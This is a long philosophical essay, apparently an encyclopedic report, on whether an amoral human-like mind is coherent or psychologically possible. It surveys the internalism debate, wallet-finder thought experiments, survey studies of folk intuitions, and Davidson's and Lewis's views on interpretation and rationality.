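# Is an Amoral Human-like Mind Possible, and Why Is It Hard to Imagine?

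## What would an amoral mind be, and what would make it coherent?

An amoral mind gives no weight to right and wrong when it decides what to do, though it may be clever, observant and even good company. Philosophers have long asked whether such a mind could otherwise resemble a human one, and several fields now bear on the question: metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are and how they move people; the philosophy of mind; clinical work on people who seem to have little conscience; and research on how early children come to prefer kind acts to unkind ones. A related but more extreme case is a mind with no preference for good reasoning over bad. People who study these questions tend to read goodness and good sense into the minds they think about, so they find it hard to imagine a mind that has neither.

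Morality is, roughly, the practice of judging acts and people right or wrong, mainly for how they affect the interests of others, and giving those judgements weight in decisions. An amoral mind would lack this practice. Some philosophers have used the word more loosely, so that a person's morality is whatever that person values most. Hardly anyone could then be amoral, since even a miser's devotion to money would count as a morality. This report leaves that usage aside because it settles by definition whether an amoral mind is possible.

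### Amoral, immoral and wicked

An immoral person does or chooses what is wrong. Most people who do so care about right and wrong to some degree. In Immanuel Kant's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), a person with a frail will tries to do right because it is right but is too weak to follow through, and a person with a perverse will ranks self-love above the moral law. Each has some moral motive, whereas an amoral person has none for weakness or self-love to override. An amoral person need not behave badly, since habit, affection or fear of the police might keep them from wronging anybody for years.

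Wickedness, in the strictest sense, is wanting to do wrong because it is wrong. Augustine confessed to stealing some pears for no other reason, but Kant thought that only a devil, and no human being, could have such a motive. A thief with this motive pays close attention to morality because wrongness attracts him, whereas an amoral thief takes the pears because he likes them. Usage varies, however. Milo (1998), in *Virtue, Knowledge, and Wickedness*, applied the word "wickedness" to the more common defect of often preferring an act that one knows to be wrong, for the sake of wealth, for example, while keeping some concern to avoid wrongdoing. A person with this defect is immoral in the terms used above.

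People also use "amoral" for things that have no moral quality at all. Lander University's *Ethics*, a set of course notes, gives physics as an example and prefers "nonmoral" for such cases. That preference is sensible because physics, unlike an amoral mind, could never have cared about morality.

A few writers recommend amorality as a way of life. Joel Marks explained why he was abandoning morality in *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, and Ronald de Sousa published *Why It Is OK to Be Amoral* in 2024. Wayne Sumner's article "Defending Morality", the subject of the University of Toronto's *Wayne Sumner Asks Whether Morality Can Be Defended* (2026), takes up de Sousa's case. These works are mostly about whether an adult who already has moral ideas would do well to drop them. But Marks also makes a point that matters for describing any amoral mind, which is that an amoralist need not be an egoist,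 someone who pursues only his own interests. A person can be fond of others and want them to do well without thinking that he owes it to them.

### Four minds and a lost wallet

Suppose someone finds a wallet containing a lot of cash and a card with the owner's name and address. Nobody is watching, and the finder could use the money. An ordinary finder feels some pull to return it, and if she keeps the cash, she will probably feel uneasy or invent an excuse. People speaking of a mind without morality have variously had four other kinds of finder in mind.

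Someone who finds a wallet may know that keeping it is wrong and not care. Philosophers call this person an amoralist. He can explain the wrongness as well as anyone, since the money belongs to somebody else, who will miss it and has not agreed to part with it. His judgement is sincere, but it has no effect on what he wants to do. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, strictly defines an amoralist as someone who makes first-person moral judgements without any motivation to act on them. Pantazatos (2007), in *Motivation, Moral Judgement, and the Justification of Morality*, uses a wider category of amoral behaviour, which includes some cases where people know what is right but prefer their own interests. This category includes people who feel some motivation to return the wallet but a stronger one to keep it.

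We can tell the two apart by changing the story so that the wallet is empty and the owner's letterbox is within arm's reach on the finder's way home. The finder then has nothing to gain by keeping the wallet and can return it with no effort. Someone with even a trace of moral concern will return it. The amoralist may return it or not, but the fact that returning it is right will not influence him. Whether anyone could fit this description is the subject of a long dispute over motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily moved, at least a little, to do it.

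Another finder has no moral concepts. She can predict that the owner will be upset and that the police might get involved, and she may know that people around her call keeping wallets "wrong", but she doesn't herself judge that keeping it would be wrong. Her case is therefore consistent with motivational internalism, since she makes no moral judgement that could fail to move her. Milo drew a related distinction between people who never bother to consider whether an act is wrong and people who believe it is wrong and do not mind. People in his first group might still have the concept of wrongness without using it, whereas this finder lacks the concept. She may still return the wallet, either for the reward or because she dislikes the thought of the owner searching for it.

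The third finder returns the wallet and would be ashamed not to. As an infant she had no leaning towards right over wrong. She got all of it from parents, teachers and friends, through praise, scolding, stories and example. To a bystander she looks like any other honest person, and in the ordinary sense of the word she is not amoral now. She belongs on the path because her mind started without the preference, and because the same child, raised differently, might have kept the money without a qualm. "Learned" also has a fairly specific meaning here. *Innateness*, an article on the concept, points out that cuts and scratches are acquired but not learned, and that the same would be true of a language acquired by taking a pill. A conscience that came from a drug or a blow to the head would be just as foreign to a person's nature as this finder's, but it would not be learned, so that person would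 be a different case.

The last finder has no preference for good reasoning. The other three may think as clearly as anyone; the amoralist may quickly work out that nobody saw him and that the cash will cover the rent. The last finder wants money, believes the wallet contains some, and notices that picking it up is the way to get it, but is no more inclined to pick it up than to walk past or do something unrelated. It lacks instrumental rationality, the choice of effective means to whatever ends one has. It is just as indifferent about what to believe. After reading the card, it is no more inclined to conclude that the wallet belongs to the person named there than to conclude anything else.

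A mind could be indifferent to means without being indifferent to evidence, or the reverse. Indifference to evidence has a close parallel in ethics. *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation* examines whether judgements about evidence are tied to motivation in anything like the way internalists think moral judgements are. If that tie can break, the amoralist could have an epistemic counterpart, someone who sincerely judges that the evidence points to the named owner but is not at all drawn to believe it.

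This finder differs from someone who reasons badly. *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) distinguishes the irrational from the non-rational. The non-rational lies outside reason altogether, while irrationality is "a failure within the house of reason". A person who keeps the wallet against her own best judgement is irrational because she falls short of a standard she accepts. This finder accepts no such standard, so it differs from the bad reasoner roughly as the amoral differ from the immoral. The words "wants" and "believes" already fit it awkwardly, and much of the dispute about this mind is over whether they apply to it at all.

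### Two senses of "built-in"

Calling a preference for right over wrong "built in" can mean either that it is innate or that it is constitutive. An innate preference is one people have by nature, though a human being who developed differently might lack it. A liking for sweet things is a fair example, since a child without it would be unusual but would still have a mind. A constitutive preference is one that anything must have to count as a mind, or as an agent, at all. In the same way, a chess piece must move diagonally to count as a bishop, so a piece that doesn't is not a bishop, even an unusual one.

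"Innate" is hard to define. By 1895, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had identified seven separate issues over the definition of instinct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). William James thought humans had about forty instincts, while other authors listed anywhere from two to 110. More recent proposals define an innate trait as one that the genes encode, one that appears whatever the environment, one whose development resists disturbance, or a psychological disposition that the environment triggers. Some philosophers would rather drop the term from science. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, keep it but treat it as a matter of degree, so that a trait is innate to the extent that its causes lie within the organism at the time of its origin. On that account, the finder who learned all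 her morality is at one end of a scale, and most real people are presumably somewhere along it.

Evidence about infants bears on whether the preference for kind behaviour is innate. If babies with very little social experience already had it, that would count against the idea that upbringing supplies the whole preference, but it would not settle the constitutive claim. Every infant might have a preference that a mind could do without, such as a taste for sugar. A constitutive preference could also be learned, as chess players learn how bishops move. Perhaps everyone learns it, and nobody counts as a full agent until they have. Morally indifferent babies would therefore not refute the constitutive claim, though a morally indifferent adult who plainly had a mind and acted on purpose would.

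People easily shift from one sense to the other. In 1919, the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained that a writer had posited an instinct of pugnacity and then inferred that war would always be necessary. Inferring that no mind could lack a moral instinct because humans have one is a similar but larger leap.

Constitutive claims can also be abused. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, an online essay on how differently minds might work, observes that one can always declare anything built otherwise to be "by definition" not a mind. A serious constitutive claim has to explain what the supposed mind would be unable to do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Problems of Rationality*, a review of Davidson's book, reports his serious claim that any rational being must share many of our values, because understanding anyone at all requires common ground. Whether that is true is a question about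 interpretation, which studies of babies could not answer.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an amoral mind is possible could mean that it is coherent (a full description of it contains no contradiction) or that it is psychologically possible (it could arise in a creature with human perception, memory, language and emotion). Or they may have found that they can imagine such a mind, and taken this as proof that it is coherent or psychologically possible.

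Squaring the circle shows that something can be easy to imagine and still be incoherent. The task, which comes from Greek geometry, is to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. It is easy to imagine somebody succeeding, and people tried for some two thousand years. As Davidson remarks, trying is sensible if you do not know that the task is impossible. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square would need a side of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, you can construct only lengths that can be reached by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. If √π were one of them, π would also solve an equation of that kind, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it does not. A successful construction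 is therefore incoherent, but its one-line description sounds harmless, and the contradiction appears only when someone fills in the steps. A short story about a finder and a wallet could hide a contradiction in the same way.

Failure to imagine something is no better a guide to whether it is coherent. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided polygon clearly enough to tell it from one with a thousand and one sides, yet both figures are coherent. Coherence is also different from psychological possibility. There is no contradiction in a person hearing a million random digits once and reciting them perfectly, and a film could easily show it, but human memory could not do it. Anything psychologically possible must be coherent, however, so a single real case of an amoral mind would show that such a mind is both. This is why philosophers are interested in psychopathy, a clinical construct that combines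 callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct.

According to PhilPapers, philosophers debate whether the amoralist is logically, metaphysically or nomologically possible. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and nomologically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Metaphysical possibility is usually placed between these two and concerns what the natures of things permit. The stock example of a metaphysical impossibility is water that is not H₂O. Psychological possibility is a stricter standard than all three, since the laws of nature might allow a mind that no creature with human faculties could have.

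Objections to the amoralist differ in which test they concern. Internalists, as Pantazatos describes them, hold that the amoralist's position is incoherent or else that the amoralist is practically irrational. If the position is incoherent, no such finder could exist, but if he is irrational, he may well be there on the path, making a mistake by pocketing the wallet. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, notes that internalism's opponents cite everyday examples to show that amoralism is conceptually possible, which is a claim about coherence. Doubts about the finder who learned all her morality concern whether teaching alone could produce a conscience in a human child, since hardly anyone suspects a contradiction in her story.

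### What "human-like" requires

Without a condition like this, the question is too easy. A thermostat has no concern for right and wrong, and perhaps a wasp has none either, but neither is a counterexample to the claim that minds like ours need morality.

A human-like mind perceives its surroundings and remembers them, so it can recognise the wallet tomorrow as the one it found today. It knows a language well enough to follow what other people mean when they argue about whether to hand the wallet in. It also plans more than a few minutes ahead. The mind with no preference for good reasoning may fail this last requirement, if planning turns out to need that preference. That would be a result of the inquiry rather than a reason to drop the requirement at the outset.

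Emotion is the hardest requirement to specify. A human-like mind must be capable of emotions such as fear, pleasure, anger and attachment, because a mind that felt nothing would be too unlike a human one to be of much interest. But guilt can't be required, because it seems to include the thought that one has done wrong, and requiring it would rule out amoral minds by definition. It remains open whether a creature could lack guilt and keep the rest of the human emotional range, or whether it would also lose love and resentment.

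The candidate must also live among other people. A castaway who has never met anyone has little occasion to show whether he cares about right and wrong. A human-like mind depends on others and deals with them over years. It makes agreements, hears complaints about its conduct, and has to get on with neighbours who do care about right and wrong. A mind with these capacities and this kind of life counts as human-like even if it has no human ancestry or human body.

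## Can someone judge an act wrong and not care at all?

Motivational internalists think that the amoralist who finds the wallet is impossible, and externalists think he is possible. The dispute has lasted partly because three claims look plausible one at a time but are very hard to hold together:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right necessarily has some motivation to do it.
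- Beliefs alone do not motivate anyone.

Suppose that judging it right to return the wallet is just believing something, and that no belief motivates by itself. A person could then have the belief but lack whatever else motivation requires, so the link between judgement and motivation would not be necessary. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that everyone capable of moral judgement necessarily wants to do what is right. But Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, ask why every such person must have that desire, and it is hard to think of an answer.

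The claim about beliefs goes back to David Hume, and Elizabeth Anscombe's story of two shopping lists helps to explain its appeal. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If butter is on both lists but not in the trolley, the shopper should fetch some, while the detective should correct her list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. On this picture, the belief that keeping the wallet is wrong only records something, and the finder won't return it without some desire as well.

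Philosophers disagree about which claim to drop. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs. They think that judging an act wrong consists in having a desire-like attitude against it, so someone without that attitude hasn't judged it wrong. Anti-Humeans, such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, think that a moral belief can motivate a person by itself or produce the desire that does. Externalists, such as David Brink and Peter Railton, drop the necessary link between judgement and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* also describes more complicated positions. Russ Shafer-Landau gives up two of the claims, because he thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but sometimes don't. Michael Smith tries to keep a version of all three. He thinks that judging an act right is believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully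 rational, and that a rational person's desires will match that belief. Only philosophers who give up or weaken the necessary link can accept that an amoralist is possible.

### Brink's amoralist and Hare's inverted commas

Brink argued in 1989 that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as moral, and not merely as what society calls moral, yet remains unmoved by them. He concluded that nothing in the idea of a moral judgement requires motivation. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post defending Brink, adds that a frank admission of not caring about morality would be shocking but would make sense. Brink does not deny that most people care. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what morality requires, although a person without sympathy could still know what it requires.

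Imagining the amoralist does not prove that he is possible. For centuries people imagined squaring the circle, which is impossible. An internalist can say that Brink's readers have made a similar mistake by imagining a man who uses the word "wrong" and assuming that he means by it what everyone else means.

R. M. Hare had already suggested in 1952 that such a man always uses moral words in inverted commas, to report other people's standards rather than his own. Someone who dislikes the local customs does this when he writes that "justice" around here involves a lot of public beatings. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may also do it when he tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong". The amoralist knows that people call keeping the wallet wrong, but on Hare's view he has not judged it wrong himself.

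That is surely true of some people, but it does not seem to fit every case. Suppose the finder lives in a town where everybody keeps what they find. He thinks the town is wrong, argues the point well, and pockets the wallet anyway. He can't be reporting his neighbours' opinion, since he disagrees with it. Hare could reply that the finder is reporting some other standard, but if Hare's only evidence is the finder's lack of motivation, he is assuming that a real moral judgement would have motivated the finder. Milevski makes this objection in *The challenge of amoralism*, even though he is an internalist.

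In 1999, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tried to break the deadlock with a more detailed case. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. A woman called Virginia, who has risked her social position to help such a person, tells him that he is morally obliged to help. He agrees, says he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret. He may judge that he ought to help and be unmoved, he may be insincere, or he may have a weak motive that other desires outweigh. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists must rule out the first explanation whatever else we learn about Patrick, so they have to justify ruling it out.

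Bromwich replies by inventing a twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees and helps. The externalist must now rule out that Patricia's judgement, by its nature, necessarily motivated her. Which side bears the burden of proof therefore depends on which twin we discuss. That seems right, but the twins are not equally useful as evidence. Patricia's conduct fits both views, whereas a single Patrick who really was as he appeared would refute internalism.

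### Does using a word correctly show that you understand it?

Externalists often point out that amoralists apply moral words to the right things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith answered by comparing amoralists to a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her feel differences in colour on her skin. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone, and the colours of the objects explain her success. Some philosophers say she has mastered the word "red", while others say full mastery requires the capacity to have the visual experience of red. Her reliability cannot settle the dispute, since both sides accept it. Smith thought that mastery of moral words might similarly require motivation. If it does, amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

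An obvious objection is that the comparison assumes what it should prove. Redness has much to do with how things look, so a person who has never seen anything plausibly misses part of the concept. Externalists dispute that wrongness has as much to do with motivation. Smith could accept this, because he used the comparison only to show that reliable use of a word is not enough to prove mastery of the concept. The comparison does show that, but it gives no reason to think that the amoralist lacks mastery.

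Bromwich makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert speaks excellent English and can pick out sofas as well as anybody, but he has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word correctly and yet, according to Bromwich, does not understand what a sofa is. Brink-style examples therefore rely on an unstated assumption that anyone who applies "wrong" to the right acts understands it. The sofa example weakens them less than it seems to, because Albert has a strange theory about sofas that other speakers could point to as his mistake, while the wallet finder may believe everything that ordinary people believe about theft, promises and harm. Bromwich concedes this difference and claims only that someone can use a word correctly without understanding it.

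Milevski goes further and argues that the description of the amoralist is inconsistent. An amoralist would have to make a sincere moral judgement, be competent with moral concepts and be completely unmoved. Milevski imagines Michael, whom a friend persuades that eating animal products is wrong. Michael then says that the evidence convinces him he should stop but gives him no motivation at all to do so. Milevski thinks this is self-defeating in the same way as saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it". If the evidence is good enough for Michael to accept the judgement, it must give him some motivation, or else he must admit that he doesn't really accept it.

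Externalists will say that this last principle just restates internalism. Milevski replies that they cannot justify rejecting it, because nobody can establish that a person has no motivation at all. People misreport their own motives, and psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, strongly and persistently people act, which cannot detect a motive that never leads to action. But this shows only that an amoralist would be hard to recognise, not that the description of him contains a contradiction. Michael's announcement is also much less odd than the one about rain. Faraci and McPherson report that vegan philosophers frequently meet people who say much the same thing as Michael, and that the philosophers often believe them.

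### Caring about people and caring about doing right

Smith also argues from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose a woman finds a wallet in the street and thinks she may keep it, but a friend convinces her that she ought to return it. If she is good and strong-willed, we expect her to become motivated to return it, and to lose that motivation if the friend later convinces her otherwise. Internalists can explain this easily, because they hold that the motivation comes with the judgement.

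An externalist has to explain why good people's motivation changes with their moral judgement by pointing to some desire they have. Smith says a concern for wallet owners is not enough, because the explanation must work for any change of judgement. The only desire general enough is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. But a good person returns a wallet because its owner needs it, and helps a friend because she cares about the friend. Someone whose one basic desire was to do the right thing would care about these people only because it was right to care, which Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice". Since good people are not like that, he concludes that externalism gives the wrong account of them.

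Externalists have several answers. David Copp notes that a person can want to do right and also care directly about her friends. Svavarsdóttir describes the desire to be moral as a concern for what is honest, fair, kind and so on, and uses it to explain how someone who judges that she ought to do something comes to want to do it. The person need not have this desire in mind at the time, so she can comfort a distressed friend without first reflecting that comforting people is right.

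Hallvard Lillehammer argued in 1997 that a desire to do what is right, as such, can even be admirable. He describes a father who discovers that his son is a murderer and knows that going to the police will lead to the boy's execution. The father judges that he ought to go, and he does. It would be grotesque to require him to have a basic desire to send his son to his death. If a general desire to do right moves him to go, that may be to his credit.

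Faraci and McPherson suggest that externalists may not need a single desire to explain why people act on their moral judgements. Ordinary good people are kind, prudent and respectful, they love particular people, and they like to be able to justify what they do. Together, these motives would usually move them to do what they judge right. Where the motives don't, as with the distant suffering of farm animals, people often do judge without being moved. This seems to me the most natural account of the evidence, though it may not explain why motivation changes so promptly when a judgement does.

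Smith's argument is also limited because it concerns how good people come to be motivated, and the amoralist is not a good person. Even if good people didn't need a desire to do right as such, someone else might make the same judgements and not be motivated by them.

### Exceptions for the depressed, the irrational and the abnormal

Depression challenges internalism even without imagined cynics. Bromwich mentions a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. One could insist that she has some motivation, too faint for even her to notice. Many internalists prefer a weaker view called conditional internalism, which holds that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it if she also meets a further condition.

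Smith's condition is that the person is practically rational. This condition would be empty if "irrational" just meant "in whatever state stops judgements from motivating", and Milevski points out that lists of such states tend to begin with rage, grief and depression and end with "and so on". Faraci and McPherson offer a more definite standard, on which a person is irrational if her attitudes don't cohere with one another. The depressed mother is irrational by this standard, since she probably also fails to do things that she herself thinks would make her feel better. The amoralist with the wallet is a less clear case, because he wants money and takes it. His attitudes conflict only if judging an act wrong already commits him to seeing a reason against it, which is a substantial claim about morality and reason.

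Others, following James Dreier, make psychological normality the condition. They think we understand unmotivated judgements only as departures from a pattern in which judgement and motivation go together. "Normal" in this sense does not mean "common". The mother had moral concepts and acted on them before she became ill. Somebody else might grow up with no moral concepts, join a society that has them, and learn to say "ought" in the right places without ever feeling any motivation. He seems to be only copying how others use the word. Critics answer that nobody has explained very precisely what normality is.

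Bromwich complains that these versions of internalism concede too much, because once a sincere judgement can fail to motivate, internalism is hard to tell from externalism. The concession matters a great deal to whether an amoral mind is possible, because a conditional internalist can allow that the wallet finder exists and makes sincere moral judgements, as long as he is irrational or abnormal in some way.

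### A whole society of amoralists

Dreier, Jon Tresan and Matthew Bedke have defended internalism about communities. On this view, a person can judge an act wrong and not care, provided that moral judgements generally motivate people in his society. The test case is a society where they motivate nobody, such as Faraci and McPherson's imagined Anethicalia. Its people speak a language that sounds just like English, and they often say that they "ought" to save the dying and avoid hurting others, but these judgements never motivate them. Communal internalists think that the Anethicalians are not talking about what they ought to do. Bedke's version makes an exception for a society that once cared and gradually stopped.

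It is unclear how much the Anethicalian case shows. People presumably talk about kindness and cooperation because they care enough to keep track of them, yet the Anethicalians have developed a vocabulary for things they don't care about. Faraci and McPherson doubt that our reactions to such a bizarre case are good evidence. In any case, communal internalism allows for a lone amoralist, because it requires only that the amoralist's neighbours care about right and wrong. A human-like mind, as defined earlier, has such neighbours.

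Tresan has also shown that a necessary link may reveal very little about the mind. If we call any belief held on a Tuesday a "Tuesday belief", then people necessarily have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, but this follows from the definition and needs no psychological explanation. Perhaps, in the same way, an ordinary belief about harm or fairness counts as a "moral judgement" only when motivation accompanies it. The finder would then have the same belief as everyone else, and internalists would be right only that it should not be called a moral judgement.

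In *Internalists Beware*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder, who admit to having internalist intuitions themselves, apply the idea of an amoral society to actual human beings. They ask us to suppose that people evolved to keep track of right and wrong and to punish wrongdoers, but never acquired any motive to be moral themselves. People acquired only a desire to look moral, which is easier to satisfy if they also fool themselves. Some experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues fit this cynical hypothesis. Participants privately assigned a pleasant task and a dull one to themselves and a stranger, and could toss a coin to decide. Of those who did not toss the coin, 90% took the pleasant task, and so did 90% of those who said they had tossed it. When participants sat facing a mirror, the figure for those who tossed fell to 50%, which is what a fair coin would produce.

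Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the hypothesis is probably false, but they ask whether, if it were true, we would conclude that nobody had ever judged anything to be wrong. When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, because the point of calling someone a witch was to say that they had magical powers. But if the hypothesis were true, we would still want to know what our friends think is wrong, since they would still argue from those opinions and blame people for ignoring them. It seems more sensible to conclude that moral opinions exist and that we were mistaken about how they motivate. If so, the concept of a moral opinion does not require genuinely moral motivation, even in a community.

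The same argument suggests why internalism is tempting. The philosopher Saul Kripke considered whether tigers could be reptiles. If explorers found reptiles in a remote jungle that looked just like tigers, we would say that they were not tigers, because they differ from the animals we already call by that name. But if biologists discovered that all the animals we have ever called tigers were reptiles, we would say that tigers had turned out to be reptiles. So the concept of a tiger does not require it to be a mammal. According to Björnsson and Francén Olinder, internalists have been considering a case like the first one. They compare an imaginary amoralist with people whose moral opinions, they assume, do motivate them, and wrongly conclude from the difference that he is impossible.

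This is a good argument against treating internalism as true by definition, although it has gaps. The people in the cynical hypothesis usually have a motive for acting rightly, because they want to look good, so they are not as indifferent as the Anethicalians. The argument also leaves open that internalism is a discovery about what moral opinions are, just as it was a discovery that water is H₂O. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Motivational Internalism* reports that Jesse Prinz defends internalism as a psychological thesis of this kind, because he thinks intuitions alone cannot settle the matter. His evidence, as Faraci and McPherson summarise it, is that moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, that changing people's emotions can change their moral judgements, and that people with emotional deficits also have deficits in moral judgement. The first two findings show how moral judgement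 usually works, which an externalist can accept. Much therefore depends on the third, and on how to interpret the clinical evidence about psychopaths.

### What non-philosophers say about amoralists

Philosophers on both sides claim that ordinary people share their intuitions, and a few have tested this claim. In 2002 Shaun Nichols gave 26 undergraduates with no philosophical training a description of John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John has hurt and killed people for their money. He says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85% of the students said yes.

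The result did not hold up well. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. Such a large gap from the original result would rarely arise by chance, so the answer probably depends on who is asked. Björnsson and colleagues also found faults in the vignette. John could have no emotional reaction to hurting people and still have a slight motive to avoid it. Readers may say that he understands because they want to hold a killer responsible. Also, asking what he "understands" is not quite the same as asking what he believes.

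In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Strandberg and Björklund had tried to be more careful about the missing motivation. Their 176 participants, nearly all students, read about Anna, who watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and "is not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. They then said whether it could be that Anna thinks she is morally required to give. Other versions added facts about Anna's state of mind, and one replaced her with a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving.

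| Version of the story | Said yes |
|---|---|
| No further information | 76% |
| Anna is mentally healthy and functions normally | 79% |
| Anna is apathetic | 60% |
| Anna is deeply depressed | 79% |
| Anna is a psychopath | 42% |
| Nobody in the society is motivated | 72% |

These figures are evidence against conditional internalism. Conditional internalists should expect people to say yes about depressed Anna and no about healthy Anna, but the same number said yes about each. The figure for the society is weaker evidence against communal internalism, because its people are indifferent to one duty and may care about all the others. The psychopath, the stock example of an amoralist, was the only case in which most participants said no. Participants who had studied some philosophy were almost evenly split on the psychopath, while those who had studied none said no by 58 to 31.

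Björnsson and colleagues, who included both Strandberg and Björklund, object that "could it be the case?" can mean "for all we know, is it so?". Someone might then say no because Anna's indifference makes it unlikely that she thinks she ought to give. The objection is fair for the people who said no, but most people said yes. In their own studies, the team used fuller stories in which a person calls an act wrong but clearly has no motivation to avoid it, and asked what that person believes or understands. More participants credited the person with moral understanding than with moral belief, and the results suggest that a majority have some internalist conception of moral belief. Later experiments found a similar gap between knowing that an act is wrong and believing it.

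So people tend to accept amoralists when asked what someone understands or could think, and to reject them when asked what someone in fact believes. If "judges it wrong but doesn't care" were an obvious contradiction, like "married bachelor", large minorities and sometimes majorities would not accept it. A survey can't rule out a hidden contradiction, but more likely the ordinary concept of a moral judgement combines several things, such as applying the word correctly, accepting the reasons, and being moved, and has no fixed rule for cases where the person isn't moved. Björnsson and colleagues take seriously the possibility that different people have slightly different concepts.

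The two sides could agree on every other fact about the finder and still disagree about whether to call his opinion a moral judgement. He is an amoralist if it is one and closer to the finder who has no moral concepts if it isn't, but he cares equally little about right and wrong in either case.

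## Must a mind be mostly rational to count as a mind?

The wallet finder with no preference for good reasoning raises a deeper doubt than the amoralist does, because many philosophers think that anything so indifferent to reasons could not have beliefs or desires. The best-known argument for this view is Donald Davidson's, which starts with the problem of working out what a stranger thinks.

### A man with an umbrella

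A man steps out into the rain and opens an umbrella. Presumably he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off. But he would do the same if he wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas soak the people under them. Either way, opening the umbrella makes sense given what he wants and believes. Watching him for longer helps less than one might expect, because we can keep attributing an odd desire to him despite almost any evidence if we also attribute a suitably odd belief. If he puts on a raincoat too, perhaps he thinks that raincoats let in water.

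We could ask someone what he believes, but only if we understood his words. Davidson therefore imagined a radical interpreter, who has no dictionary for a speaker's language and no prior knowledge of his beliefs. If she knew his beliefs, she could work out what his sentences mean from the circumstances in which he says them, and if she knew what they meant, she could learn his beliefs by listening, but she starts out knowing neither.

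Davidson thought that the interpreter could at least tell when the man holds a sentence true, even before she knows what it means. Suppose he agrees to "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when the sky is clear. She assumes that he can see the weather and is right about it, so she guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. She does the same for other sentences about things in plain view, and looks for recurring words to work out what each contributes to a sentence's meaning. She also assumes that he rarely contradicts himself, which helps her find his words for "not" and "if". Then she tries her theory on new sentences and revises it where it implies that he said something bizarre. To cover desires as well, Davidson borrowed a method from decision theory for working out from people's choices how much they value various outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are.

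She has been following the principle of charity, which requires her to take the man to be largely right and reasonable by her own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which concerns how a person's thoughts fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. The umbrella case depends mostly on correspondence. The man has stood under umbrellas before and can feel whether his hair is wet, so believing that they soak people would be a large and unexplained mistake. To keep believing this, he would also need further false beliefs about water, cloth and his own hair.

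Davidson thought the name "charity" was misleading, because an interpreter has no choice but to be charitable. A person can hold a false belief only if they also hold many related true ones. To believe wrongly that an umbrella is broken, someone must know roughly what umbrellas are and what they do. In 1983 Stephen Stich described the real case of Mrs T, who had been shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley and who lost much of her memory in old age. When people asked what had happened to McKinley, she still said that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to maintain that she still believed he had been assassinated. When the surrounding beliefs disappear, the words no longer seem to express a belief about anything in particular.

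Davidson concluded that a creature must be largely rational to have a mind, not just to be understood by others. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes him as starting from the constraints on a successful radical interpreter and inferring what correct attributions of belief require. *The limit of charity and agreement* objects that radical interpretation is a special case, so charity is not a principle for all interpretation. We do usually share a language with the people we interpret, but Davidson could reply that somebody had to learn that language by assuming that its speakers were mostly right about what was in front of them. A harder objection is that a creature might have beliefs that no interpreter could discover. Davidson can answer this only if there is nothing more to having a belief than what a well-informed interpreter could find, and a philosopher who identifies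 beliefs with particular brain states will reject that.

### Lewis and Dennett on making sense of people

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. He asked which principles would then determine what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis distinguished two demands. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Karl might open an umbrella because he wants to stay dry, or because he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas soak people, and both explanations meet this demand. The second, which Lewis called "charity", is that Karl must have, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires that he ought to have by our standards, given his experience. Normally only the first explanation meets it, but if every umbrella Karl had ever opened had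 tipped a pint of water over him, charity would favour the belief that umbrellas soak people.

Lewis returned to the point in 1983, when he warned that if beliefs and desires only have to fit behaviour, far too many combinations of them will qualify. An interpreter can distort the beliefs and then adjust the desires to compensate, as with the man who wants to get wet.

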